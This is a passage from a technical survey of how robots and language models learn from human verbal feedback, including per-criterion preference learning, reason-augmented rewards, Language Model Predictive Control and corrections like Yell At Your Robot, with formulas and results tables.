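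An improved version, the pragmatic model, treats a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and assumes that features the teacher leaves out matter less. Sumers and colleagues tested their programs with 148 new teachers. Over ten rounds, the pragmatic model averaged 42.8% of the maximum score, compared with 34.7% for the basic version and 44.3% for human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score. A neural network trained to predict rewards directly from remarks and behaviour reached 35.0%. It mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

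The game made it easy to identify the subject of a remark, because a short list of words covered every colour and shape. No such list connects "gently" to the movements of a robot's joints. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, trained networks to make this connection. One network turns a trajectory into a vector φ, and another turns a phrase such as "move farther from the stove" into a vector ψ. The training data consist of pairs of trajectories, A and B, with a phrase that describes how B differs from A, whether or not anyone would prefer B:

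loss = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

The loss is small when the change from A to B points in the same direction as the phrase. Adding ψ to φ then approximates the position of an attempt with the requested change.

To learn what a person wants, the system shows one attempt and asks for a phrase. It interprets the phrase as a preference for the imagined attempt at φ + ψ over the one on the screen. Because the person could have asked for a different change, the system also infers that they prefer this change to the alternatives, which is the same reasoning Jeon and colleagues apply to human choices in general. One phrase therefore yields several comparisons, and the person watches only one attempt.

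In one study, ten people taught a real robot arm to fetch a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each person answered 20 questions with phrases and 20 with ordinary comparisons. Answering with a phrase took 11.3% less time, including the typing, and people rated phrases 23.9% higher on average in a survey. Nine people called phrases time-efficient and only one said this of comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, against six for phrases).

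The robot in this study learned to choose among 32 recorded trajectories, so it never had to produce a new movement. The phrases in its training data described only speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a way to choose the most informative attempt to show next. This raised survey ratings by another 8.31% on average, although people's ratings of the robot's chosen behaviour did not differ reliably.

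### A separate score for each criterion

These methods use words to improve a single reward, whereas FPL keeps a separate score for each criterion. Annotators watch two whole attempts side by side and, for each criterion, choose the better one or mark a tie. The system discards ties.

On the physical robot, the reward model is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives images from two cameras and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" At each sampled moment it outputs a number based on the images so far, and the sum of these numbers is the attempt's score on that criterion. Because the criterion is part of the question, a single model can handle all the criteria, and it can learn that "speed" and "fast" mean nearly the same thing.

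Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss once for each criterion:

reward loss = −Σ log σ(r(better attempt, criterion) − r(other attempt, criterion))

The sum runs over every criterion on which the person judged the pair. Suppose the model currently gives the two toast attempts these scores:

| Criterion | Gripper fingers | Spatula | Person's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene | 0.2 | 1.2 | Spatula | 0.31 |
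| Quality of plating | 1.5 | −0.5 | Fingers | 0.13 |

The total loss is 0.44. The person prefers a different attempt on each criterion, but the answers don't conflict because they concern different scores.

The system then rescales the scores for each criterion so that they have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one over all the recorded attempts. After rescaling, the attempt with the fingers might become "hygiene: −1.0, quality of plating: 1.0", and the attempt with the spatula "hygiene: 1.0, quality of plating: −1.0". The policy, a fine-tuned version of π0.5, receives this text along with the instruction and learns to imitate the attempt's actions:

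policy loss = −Σ log π(action | observation, criterion 1: score 1, …, criterion K: score K)

The sum covers every step of every attempt, including the bad ones. When the robot is running, the researchers set the scores themselves. They might ask for "hygiene: 1.5, quality of plating: 1.5", a combination that neither recorded attempt achieved.

This resembles advantage conditioning in π*0.6, except that the policy receives a number for each criterion instead of a single line marked positive or negative. Another difference is that RECAP evaluates each moment separately, while FPL attaches the same scores to every action in an attempt. The reward model may detect the moment when the toast falls, but the policy receives only the total for each criterion. FPL's scores therefore show more clearly what was wrong with an attempt, but the policy still has to learn which actions were responsible.

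The researchers can repeat the process in rounds by collecting new attempts, asking for new comparisons and retraining both networks. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, annotators at first judged mainly whether each fold had happened. Once the folds were reliable, they paid more attention to wrinkles and the final alignment.

### Results on a physical arm

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* tests the method on four tasks with a Franka arm, running 20 trials per method on each task. The arm had to set a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup, put toast on a plate, fold a pair of shorts three times, and put a cube into whichever of three bowls was chosen.

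The experiments compared FPL with four other policies. One imitated the original demonstrations, and another also imitated the robot's own successful attempts. The remaining two learned from overall preferences. One of these used as many pairs of attempts as FPL, and the other used many more so that the number of judgments was similar to FPL's.

| Method | Set the table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
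|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and successes | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preferences, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL's average success rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method, which imitated attempts chosen using success labels. Overall preferences did no better than success labels on average, so the gain came from separating the criteria rather than from comparisons alone. The toast results fit this explanation best, since the robot succeeded in only 10% of its trials with 1,492 overall comparisons.

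The policies trained on success labels learned where to put the plates but often dropped them, since the labels didn't reward care.

The cube task favours FPL, because a single score for overall quality can't specify which of three bowls to use. Without this task, FPL still leads the next best method by 33 points. The individual results are less certain. On the shorts, FPL's 25-point lead over the best alternative is about 1.7 times its standard error. The errors reported for the table are about half what 20 pass-or-fail trials would produce, so those figures probably include credit for each item placed.

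The physical tests did not include advantage conditioning, so the only method with a sparse reward was imitation of successes, which learns nothing from failed attempts. FPL may do better than RECAP on a real robot, but these experiments don't show it.

The experiments are also a limited test of letting people choose the criteria. The researchers listed the criteria in advance for three of the four tasks, and only the annotators who judged the toast named their own.

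### Sparse rewards and preferences in simulation

The researchers did test advantage conditioning in simulation. In one task, called object rearrangement, an arm had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. The demonstrations contained few complete successes.

| Method | Success rate | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.02 |
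| Imitation of demonstrations and successes | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Advantage conditioning | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Imitation weighted by average criterion score | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Overall preferences, 70 pairs | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Overall preferences, 350 pairs | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| FPL, 70 pairs judged on five criteria | 0.84 | 0.09 |

FPL does much better than the methods that use success labels, probably because comparisons can still rank attempts that fail. It differs from the better of the two versions with overall preferences by only 0.05, which is within the reported error. Most of the benefit in this task came from using comparisons of any kind, while on the physical arm most of it came from comparing attempts on separate criteria. This may be because the simulated criteria, such as correct order and no dropping, conflict less often than speed and care do.

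Advantage conditioning might also be able to do better than it did in this table. The researchers calculated the advantage over a single step, whereas π*0.6 calculates it over 50 steps during fine-tuning. They also trained a small network from scratch instead of starting from a large model that could already do much of the task.

The weighted version used FPL's reward model, averaged the scores for all the criteria, and gave more weight to attempts with a high average. It succeeded only 18% of the time, so success depends on how the policy uses detailed judgments as well as on having them.

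The second simulated task tested whether a policy could combine qualities that had never appeared together in its demonstrations. The arm had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left-hand peg but only slow ones on the right. FPL succeeded every time and took about 253 simulation steps, compared with 334 for the next fastest method and more than 390 for overall preferences.

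When the researchers asked the same policy for the left-hand peg, it again succeeded every time, in 242 steps. The policies trained on overall preferences could also switch pegs, succeeding 96% to 97% of the time, but needed more than 370 steps. FPL's advantage here was that it could control speed separately from the choice of peg.

The reward model in these simulations had a fixed output for each criterion and took no text as input. The results therefore support keeping the scores separate, but they do not measure how well the model interprets criteria that people write themselves.

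### What the extra judgments cost

For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of attempts and made about 1,477 judgments, or five per pair. They used 41 different labels, including "jerky motion" and "cleanliness", which the researchers grouped into six topics.

Much of the work in a comparison is watching the two videos. With FPL, people watch them once and then answer several questions, and they gave each label about 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference. At that rate, five judgments on a pair take about 2.7 times as long as one overall preference, so the 295 pairs took roughly as much time as 800 ordinary comparisons.

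Five judgments can also provide fewer than five bits of information. If the faster attempt is almost always the smoother one, the answer about smoothness adds little to the answer about speed. Separate questions are most useful when an attempt that is better on one criterion is often worse on another, as when the robot uses the spatula but drops the toast.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* lists three limitations. The method needs human judgments, so it takes more human effort than learning without supervision. Someone also has to choose which scores to request when the robot runs, and requesting scores far above any in the training data may have unpredictable effects. Finally, the policy accepts only a fixed set of criteria. The 41 labels for the toast became five in the policy's input, so a user who later cares about crumbs would have to retrain the policy.

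### Preferences with reasons

A simpler way to get more from a comparison is to ask for one overall preference and the reason for it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses these reasons to stop a reward model from learning the wrong cause of a preference. Suppose a person wants the robot to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the attempt with the large box. A reward model can predict every answer from colour alone, and if it does, it will choose a small red box over a large blue one.

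More comparisons of the same kind don't solve this problem, but the words "because it picks up the large box" can. The method represents each attempt as a vector φ and the reason as a vector ψ. It splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

reason part = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

remainder = φ − reason part

The reward is the sum of the reason part and the remainder. Suppose the attempt with the large red box gets 1 from the reason part and 2 from the remainder, while the attempt with the small blue box gets 0 from both. The totals of 3 and 0 correctly predict the person's choice. If the colours are swapped, the large blue box gets 1 and the small red box gets 2, so the model predicts the wrong choice. Training with the reason requires the reason part to explain the preference by itself. In the strict version, training also pushes the two remainders to be equal,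 which removes the reward for being red.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated cubes by reversing the link between size and colour after training. The table shows how often reward models that learned all four tasks from camera images still gave the correct attempt the higher score.

| Training | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
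| Preferences, with a second score for the reason | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| Strict split between reason and remainder | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

A model trained only on the pick-up task, without reasons, was right 17% of the time, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to follow the colour.

In a version that used object positions, sizes and colours instead of images, increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy on the pick-up task from 57% to 69% without reasons and from 73% to 91% with them. People might not need to explain every choice, since accuracy with 1,000 comparisons was 82% when all of them had reasons and 78% when only a quarter did.

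The strict version works best when the stated reason is the only important difference between the attempts. If someone prefers an attempt "because it was faster" and it was also gentler, strict training discourages the model from rewarding the gentleness, even if the person cared about it. In another simulated test, the attempts varied in quality, the reasons varied too, and the misleading feature was the background colour. The strict version was right 71% and 76% of the time on two tasks. A looser version, which only requires the part tied to the stated reason to differ more than the rest, reached 79% and 90%.

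People can also give the wrong reason. They may mention whatever comes to mind first, or justify a choice they made on a general impression, and the method would then build the reward around the wrong feature. The experiments by Hwang and colleagues don't measure this risk, because a program generated all the reasons from the true reward and all the tests took place in simulation.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of routes through a simulated off-road area. People chose the better route and ticked reasons from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the ticked reasons. The researchers also tested regularisation by penalising rewards that were very large or changed abruptly from one step to the next. They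 added the learned reward to an ordinary task reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators then compared the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 67% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
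| Preferences with regularisation | 75% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| Preferences, reasons and regularisation | 78% | 67% | 73% | 80% |

Preferences with reasons worked better than preferences alone, but regularisation did at least as well without asking people for more information. At the higher weight, adding reasons to regularisation lowered the success rate, although the robot kept slightly further from obstacles.

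The reward model had different opportunities to go wrong in the two projects. Nayak and colleagues gave it relevant measurements, such as progress and distance to obstacles, and compared routes through the same terrain, so it had nothing like the red box to mislead it. Splitting the reward also stops it from depending on something other than the reason, which predicting the reason as an extra task does not. A reason is therefore most valuable when an irrelevant difference between attempts happens to match people's choices, as can easily occur with camera images.

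FPL doesn't have this protection. If every hygienic attempt in the data used a blue plate, its hygiene score could depend on the colour of the plate. But with FPL, people also compare attempts on criteria they would leave out if they gave only a single reason. Someone who prefers an attempt "because it was faster" may not have noticed that the arm banged the cup down, and a separate question about care gives them a reason to check.

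## Language Model Predictive Control: learning from whole conversations

In Freeform Preference Learning, people compare finished attempts one pair at a time, and each answer can be understood by itself, whereas the remarks in a conversation depend on one another. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes Language Model Predictive Control (LMPC), a Google DeepMind system that learns from whole conversations.

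The goal of Language Model Predictive Control was to improve teachability, meaning the average number of messages a person has to send before the robot does the task. An average of one would mean the robot always succeeded on the first instruction.

### From a remark to a movement

The person types into a chat window next to a simulated robot. A language model, Google's PaLM 2-S, replies with a program of about 10 to 15 lines. The program defines a dense reward for this one request rather than specifying how the joints should move. It lists distances to shrink or positions to reach, with a weight for each. A motion planner then searches in simulation for movements that maximize this reward, and the robot carries them out while the planner keeps updating the plan.

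The model's prompt describes the robot, lists the functions it can use and gives one or two example sessions. In one example, a person asks a one-armed robot to move an apple to the left. The resulting program rewards the robot for bringing its gripper close to the apple, looks up the apple's position, and rewards the robot for moving the apple to a point 20 centimetres to the left. The person watches, rates the reply as good and types "A bit more to the left." The next program keeps the gripper near the apple and moves the target further left. The second message doesn't name an object or give a distance, so the model has to take both from the previous turn. It also has to rewrite the whole program each time, which keeps earlier requests in effect.

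Programs can also chain several rewards. To pass an apple from one hand to the other, one program brings the left gripper to the apple, sets a target 25 centimetres higher and waits until the apple is in the air. It then rewards a small distance between the apple and the right hand, and sets the weight of the left gripper's reward to zero so that the left hand lets go.

The median turn took 56 seconds, most of which the person spent watching the robot. Each session covered one task and ended when the person pressed a button to mark success. If the robot hadn't done the task after seven messages, the session counted as a failure.

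### Two speeds of learning

Within a session, the system learns in context from everything the person has typed and every program the model has written so far. The robot can respond to a remark within seconds, but the next person who wants the apple moved has to start from the beginning.

The slower kind of learning is fine-tuning on saved sessions. It can teach the model facts about particular tasks, but its main purpose is to make the model respond better to remarks in general, so that people need to make fewer of them in later sessions. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

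The training data came from 299 successful sessions with 35 people who were neither researchers nor engineers and didn't know how the language model or the robot code worked. A larger version of PaLM 2 then reworded each instruction and remark in five ways, without changing the programs. This brought the training set to about three million tokens.

### Messages as observations

LMPC treats the conversation as a reinforcement-learning loop in which each program is an action and the person's next message is an observation. The reward is 1 if the person presses the success button at the end. Sumers and colleagues instead turned each remark into a sentiment score and worked out rewards from the scores.

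Each message reveals only part of the person's intention. This resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of decisions made without seeing the whole situation. Liang and colleagues came to treat this as an analogy, because the hidden part of the situation would have to include everything that influences what the person types next, which is hard to define.

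If h stands for the person's messages and c for the model's programs, a successful session is the sequence h₀, c₀, h₁, c₁, …, success. Fine-tuning makes everything after the first instruction as probable as possible:

log P(c₀, h₁, c₁, …, success | prompt, h₀)

This splits into a sum with one term for each program and one for each message. The program terms teach the model what to write, and the message terms teach it what a person is likely to say after a given program. In robotics, a network that predicts what happens after an action is called a dynamics model, and planners use such models to compare actions before trying them. LMPC's dynamics model predicts people's reactions. It processes only text, so it has to predict a complaint from the program without seeing the movement that the person will see.

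### Planning with imagined replies

Model predictive control is an established method in robotics. A planner imagines several possible futures, takes the first action of the best one, observes the result and plans again. LMPC does this with conversations:

1. After each real message, the model writes eight different continuations of the session. Each contains its own programs and the person's imagined replies.
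2. The system keeps the continuations that reach an end within 4,096 tokens. Because the model has learned only from successful sessions, the system treats every ending as a success.
3. It picks the continuation with the fewest turns and sends only its first program to the robot.
4. The person watches and types a real reply, which replaces the imagined one, and the process starts again.

If no continuation reaches an end, the system picks one at random.

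Suppose someone asks the table-setting arm to move the cup away from the edge. In one imagined continuation, the first program moves the cup 5 centimetres, the person types "further", and a second program that moves it 15 centimetres succeeds. In another, the first program moves the cup 15 centimetres and succeeds at once. The system chooses the second continuation, making the correction before the person has to ask for it, because it receives a reward of 1 for success minus a fixed penalty for each turn. With a penalty of 0.1, the two continuations have total rewards of 0.8 and 0.9.

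The imagined person may be too easily satisfied, and picking the shortest of eight continuations favours this mistake, much as a policy exploits the errors of a reward model. The person's next real message limits the effect of such mistakes. When a reviewer asked whether the shortest continuation was the best choice, Liang and colleagues agreed that separating the benefit of the search from that of training on whole sessions would be valuable, but they left this to later work, so it is unclear how much the search adds.

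### Results on unseen tasks

The project covered 78 tasks on five types of robot: a robot dog, a mobile robot with one arm, a pair of small arms with grippers, a pair of large arms without hands, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. The tasks ranged from giving a high-five to inserting a plug. The researchers used 51 tasks for training and kept 27 for testing. For each session, the software picked a model at random without showing the person which one.

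Liang and colleagues compared LMPC with the original model and two other methods. The retrieval method left the weights unchanged. It looked up five similar instructions from past sessions and added them to the prompt, along with the programs that had eventually worked. The final-answer method fine-tuned the model to produce the last, successful program directly from the first instruction, without the conversation in between.

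These are the results on the unseen tasks. The last column gives the share of sessions that later succeeded, among those the first reply did not solve.

| Method | Success | Turns per successful session | Success on the first turn | Success after feedback, if the first turn failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.4% | 2.4 | 17.5% | 27% |
| Retrieval | 51.9% | 2.0 | 27.9% | 33% |
| Final answer only | 59.4% | 1.6 | 41.7% | 31% |
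| LMPC | 66.3% | 1.9 | 34.8% | 48% |

The final-answer method solved the most sessions on the first turn, but LMPC used feedback much better. The sessions the final-answer method had left may have been harder, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because LMPC also solved twice as many sessions on the first turn as the original model and still did far better than it on the rest.

Liang and colleagues suggest using the final-answer model for the first reply and LMPC after that. If LMPC kept its 48% success rate on the sessions the first reply didn't solve, overall success would rise to about 70%, but they didn't test the combination.

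Each model had roughly 350 sessions, about a third of them presumably on unseen tasks. At that sample size, LMPC's 27-point lead over the original model is about four times its standard error, while its 7-point lead over the final-answer method is only slightly larger than its standard error. The gap between 48% and 31% after feedback is about twice its standard error. On training tasks, the final-answer method succeeded more often overall, 56.0% against 51.9%, although LMPC again made better use of feedback.

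People becoming better teachers during the study can't explain much of the gain, because their success rates with the original model changed by less than one point on average between the first and second halves of the experiments.

LMPC also helped with robots that were not used in training. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on sessions with the dog, the mobile robot and the small arms, then tested it on the other two robots, whose programs use different functions. LMPC raised success by 31.5 points over the original model, while the final-answer method raised it by 18.6. This suggests that the model learned something general about responding to remarks, as well as which programs suit which tasks.

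### Conditioning on the best teachers

Some people were much better than others at getting the robot to succeed, and LMPC uses this difference by adding a user label to the prompt. Liang and colleagues scored each person by their success rate, weighting difficult tasks more heavily, and selected the top quarter. During training, sessions from these 10 people carried the label "top-user", and every other session carried its own user's ID. When the system was in use, the prompt always contained "top-user", regardless of who was typing.

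The "top-user" label resembles the line "Advantage: positive" in π\*0.6. It leads the model to predict the clear remarks of a skilled teacher and to write the kind of programs that suited such remarks in past conversations.

The 10 best teachers supplied only about 11% of the training data and taught 11 of the training tasks. On the dog and the mobile robot, success on unseen tasks fell by 10.5 points without the label, and by 21.7 points when the model learned only from the best teachers' sessions. The corresponding drops for the final-answer method were 26.1 and 13.6 points. So the other teachers' sessions were valuable even though they were worse on average, because they covered more tasks and more ways of asking.

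Success on unseen tasks rose by 26.3 points for the best teachers and 18.9 points for other people, so the label didn't help only those who already taught in that style. But the teaching score relies on people's own success labels, so a high score could reflect lenient labeling rather than skilled teaching. GPT-4 classified the best teachers' messages as kinder than other people's and as using fewer numbers, which fits either explanation. One of the best teachers compared the robot to a toddler who knows terms "from a university physics textbook", and recommended short, simple sentences.

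### The test on physical robots

All the training data came from simulation, but Liang and colleagues also tested the models on eight tasks with a real robot dog and a real mobile arm, running four or five sessions per task with each model. Average success rose from 53.8% with the original model to 75% with LMPC. Successful sessions rose from 19 to 26 out of 35, and with so few sessions the size of the gain is uncertain. Most of the gain came from hopping and trotting.

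The average number of turns in successful sessions stayed at 2.9. A better model can lower this average by needing fewer corrections, but it can also raise it by succeeding in long sessions that would otherwise have failed and not been counted. The second effect doesn't fully explain the result, because both models always succeeded at putting the dog into a "downward dog" pose, yet LMPC needed 2.8 turns and the original model needed 1.3.

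Other failures had little to do with language, and even a perfect reply to the person's remark would not have prevented them. With LMPC, the simulated arm knocked over a drinks can every time, but the real arm managed it only 20% of the time because it couldn't move fast enough. The robot dog often fell when it had to hop and turn at once.

### What did the conversation contribute?

LMPC's use of conversation still depends on a binary success label. The label determines which sessions the model learns from, and the planner searches for a predicted success. People also rated single replies as good or bad, but the researchers used these ratings only to evaluate the models.

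When Liang and colleagues added failed sessions, which show how people react to bad programs, and had the model predict the outcome at the end, success on unseen tasks fell by 14 points, to about the level of retrieval. They suggest that fewer of the eight continuations then ended in success, which left the planner less to choose from, and that the model may have blended successful and failed conversations. In early experiments, labelling each session in advance as a success or a failure didn't help. RECAP learned from robots' failed attempts with a similar label, but it labelled single actions. A failed conversation may contain several good replies, and one label for the whole session doesn't show which they were.

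The comparison with the final-answer method is the best evidence that the remarks helped. Both methods learned from the same successful sessions, but LMPC also learned from the exchanges leading up to the final answer, and it did better after feedback. However, LMPC also ran a search that the final-answer method didn't, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the remarks.

Some of the success after feedback may also have come from having another try. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with language models that solved mathematics, programming, language and visual puzzles. A model attempted each problem up to ten times, either with advice from another model after each failure or without advice. On mathematics, retrying alone raised accuracy by 20.7 points, and retrying with advice from the best available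 advisor raised it by 36.9. Across the four kinds of problem, retrying alone produced 43% to 56% of the gain that came with the best advice.

LMPC's experiments didn't include a condition where people could type only "try again", so we don't know how much the content of their remarks helped. The reply ratings suggest that the model often failed to use those remarks. On unseen tasks, people rated only 26.5% of LMPC's later replies as good, compared with 18.1% for the original model. Ignoring feedback was also the most common failure the researchers identified, occurring in 11.3% of LMPC's sessions.

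Cupiał and colleagues also found that the gain depended more on which model received the advice than on which model gave it. This supports training the robot's model to respond to feedback, rather than only training people to give it well.

The two speeds of learning were supposed to reinforce each other, with better models producing better conversations to train on. Liang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning again on sessions with the first fine-tuned models. Success on unseen tasks fell by 1.9 points for LMPC and 4.7 for the final-answer method. They suggest the new data were too similar to the old.

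### Training on verbal feedback without scalar rewards

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and a current language model would probably write much better robot programs without fine-tuning, so LMPC's success rates are now mainly of historical interest. Its approach to feedback is still relevant, and most later work has used language models outside robotics.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, object to turning feedback into a single number, or scalar. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8, although they call for different changes. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, puts the feedback into the model's input. The model learns to produce an answer o from a question x and the feedback c that the answer received. When someone uses the model, the input contains the feedback they would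 like to be able to give, such as "correct and clear". The ideal result is

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · P(c | x, o)

where π_ref is the original model and P(c | x, o) is the probability that the answer would receive this feedback. Suppose the original model answers correctly 30% of the time, and a reviewer would write "correct and clear" about 80% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Asked for an answer that would earn this comment, the new model is correct 87% of the time. RECAP's default formula works in the same way, with a fixed line of text where this method has a whole sentence.

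A second stage repeats the process online. The model writes an answer conditioned on a positive comment, receives a new comment on that answer, and trains on the answer and the new comment together. On five mathematics benchmarks, the original model's average accuracy was 27.0%. The first stage raised it to 28.8%, and the second raised it to 38.7%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, reached 38.4% using numerical scores from the same reviewer.

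The reviewer was a language model, GPT-5-nano, and no people took part. When it imitated the vague comments of ordinary users instead of a professional's, accuracy fell by 2.5 points in a comparison with a less well-tuned setup. Verbal feedback could also make training unstable. If the requested comment praised concise answers, the model wrote shorter ones, received more praise for being concise, and shortened them further. The researchers solved this by removing comments about length.

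Luo and colleagues still used the reviewer's scores to choose which comments counted as positive, and in the first stage they selected one correct and one incorrect answer per question. As in LMPC, a simple judgment of success selected the data, but the training objective contained no reward. Their method handles only one answer and one comment at a time.

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) uses whole conversations and comes closest to LMPC's central idea. A student model attempts a problem, and a teacher model that can see the solution gives hints without revealing it. Reinforcement learning then trains the student with a reward of 1 if it solves the problem within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise. After training only on mathematics, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also used hints better in other subjects.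 Its accuracy on language puzzles with feedback rose from 42% to 56%, but stayed at about 42% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers.

In a further experiment, the student also learned to predict the teacher's comments, much as LMPC predicts a person's replies. It could then criticise and revise its own answers, and it did better this way than with hints from a teacher that knew the solution. LMPC instead uses its predictions to choose a program before anyone has seen it.

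Training on conversations can leave the first answer weak, as it did in LMPC compared with the final-answer method. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns improved the later answers but hardly changed the first one. The paper develops training objectives that use the feedback to improve the first answer as well. This matters for robots because a person who has already explained how to hold a cup shouldn't have to explain it again the next day.

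*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for software assistants while people use them. A second model reads each user reply and extracts a score of +1, 0 or −1. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model also writes a short hint. The assistant's model then calculates how it would have answered with the hint in its input, and training moves its ordinary answers in that direction. Scores are available for more turns than hints are, but hints contain more information. In tests with simulated users, the assistant adapted to each user's preferences within about 10 sessions. Unlike LMPC, the method doesn't need the user to press a success button.

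### Robots and dialogue in 2026

LMPC's language model wrote programs, so a remark only had to change a few lines of code. A vision-language-action model produces movements directly, and it may never have learned what a remark about its own motion means. In *RoboThink* (2026), an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, watched for problems with a simulated robot's motion and sent written feedback to its policy. Without further training, adding the feedback to the instruction made the policy worse. Training the policy to act on the feedback raised its success rate from 9% to 87% in one set of tests and from 42% to 84% in another. Similar training on corrected movements without the text reached only 0% and 22%.

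Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and improve the instructions it receives. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) trains a separate model to choose those instructions. It searches among sentences close to a description of what the robot is doing, and measures how much each sequence of sentences improves the robot's success compared with repeating the original instruction. The method also tries to avoid intervening in unfamiliar situations, where a new sentence might do harm.

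LMPC's model could reply to a person only with a program, so it couldn't ask what "a bit" meant. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) train language models to ask for feedback as well as use it. Their models became better at tasks in which important information emerges only over several turns. Lindahl (2026) describes a physical robot at Carnegie Mellon University that also asks questions. It ignores casual remarks, but if a person says the pressure from its arm feels uneven, it asks where the problem is and adjusts.

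Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful conversation. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, let a social robot learn how fast and how much to talk during more than 1,400 encounters with the public. They compared three binary rewards: a good rating from the user, a conversation that reached a proper close, and a conversation of at least two turns. Each reward led the robot to favour different ways of speaking. The two-turn reward would suit LMPC badly, because in LMPC a second turn means the first program failed.

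Data for training robots on dialogue are still limited. LeRobot, whose open-source dataset format used to store one sentence per attempt, now lets developers record plans, questions and interjections when they occur. *Talk to Act* (2026) provides conversations between people and robots with the intended actions marked, but a program generated the conversations, and the robot doesn't yet report its own state. Generated conversations can also miss confusions that arise when a person looks at a real scene. Liang and colleagues had to add arrows marked "left" and "right" to the simulation of their pair of large robot arms to help people give directions.

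## Yell At Your Robot, CorrectVLA and CoachSI: what one sentence can correct

A person watching a robot often wants to say just one thing, such as "a bit lower" or "now turn on the stove", rather than hold a conversation like those in Language Model Predictive Control. How much that sentence helps depends on how the system uses it. The robot can follow it once and discard it, or store the correction and replay it in every later attempt. The sentence can also become training data, which changes the policy so that nobody has to repeat it.

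### Obeying a remark once

*No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) lets a person steer a robot arm with a joystick and change what the joystick does by giving instructions. The joystick has two axes, but the gripper can move and turn in six ways, so a small network decides what each axis controls. After the instruction "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick brings the gripper to the book. If the book reaches the shelf at a slant, the person says "tilt down a little bit", and the stick then tilts the gripper. When the problem is solved, the person presses a button to end the correction.

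Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as opening a drawer. They completed significantly more tasks with it than with the same kind of joystick control without corrections, or with an autonomous policy. But the network interprets each remark in isolation, so it can't handle "no, the other way". Some participants also gave so many corrections that they were steering the arm one axis at a time.

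### Yell At Your Robot: learning which command to give

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) made a robot follow a person's corrections immediately and also learn from them. The two-armed robot has two policies. The low-level policy turns camera images and a short command, such as "pick up the sponge", into movements. The high-level policy looks at the last few seconds of images and chooses a new command about every four seconds. When a person says "stop" and then "move a bit to the left", the correction replaces the high-level policy's command.

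The system saves the sentence with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the person spoke. Fine-tuning then teaches the high-level policy to give the same command in similar situations. The low-level policy doesn't change, so the saved data don't have to include movements and nobody has to steer the arms. The method works like HG-DAgger, except that the person corrects commands instead of movements.

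The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose. The gain varied between the stages of each task.

| Task | While a person corrected the robot | After fine-tuning, with nobody helping |
|---|---|---|
| Pack three items into a small bag | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Prepare a bag of trail mix | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Clean sweets off a plate | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

Each result comes from 20 trials, so a gain of 20 points means four more successes and could be partly luck. The gains appeared in all three tasks, which makes them more convincing. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics. For the bag task, they added 2,028 segments to the 41,517 in the original recordings. The high-level policy rarely corrected anything before fine-tuning, but afterwards it gave commands such as "open the gripper wider" before the robot tried a grasp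 again.

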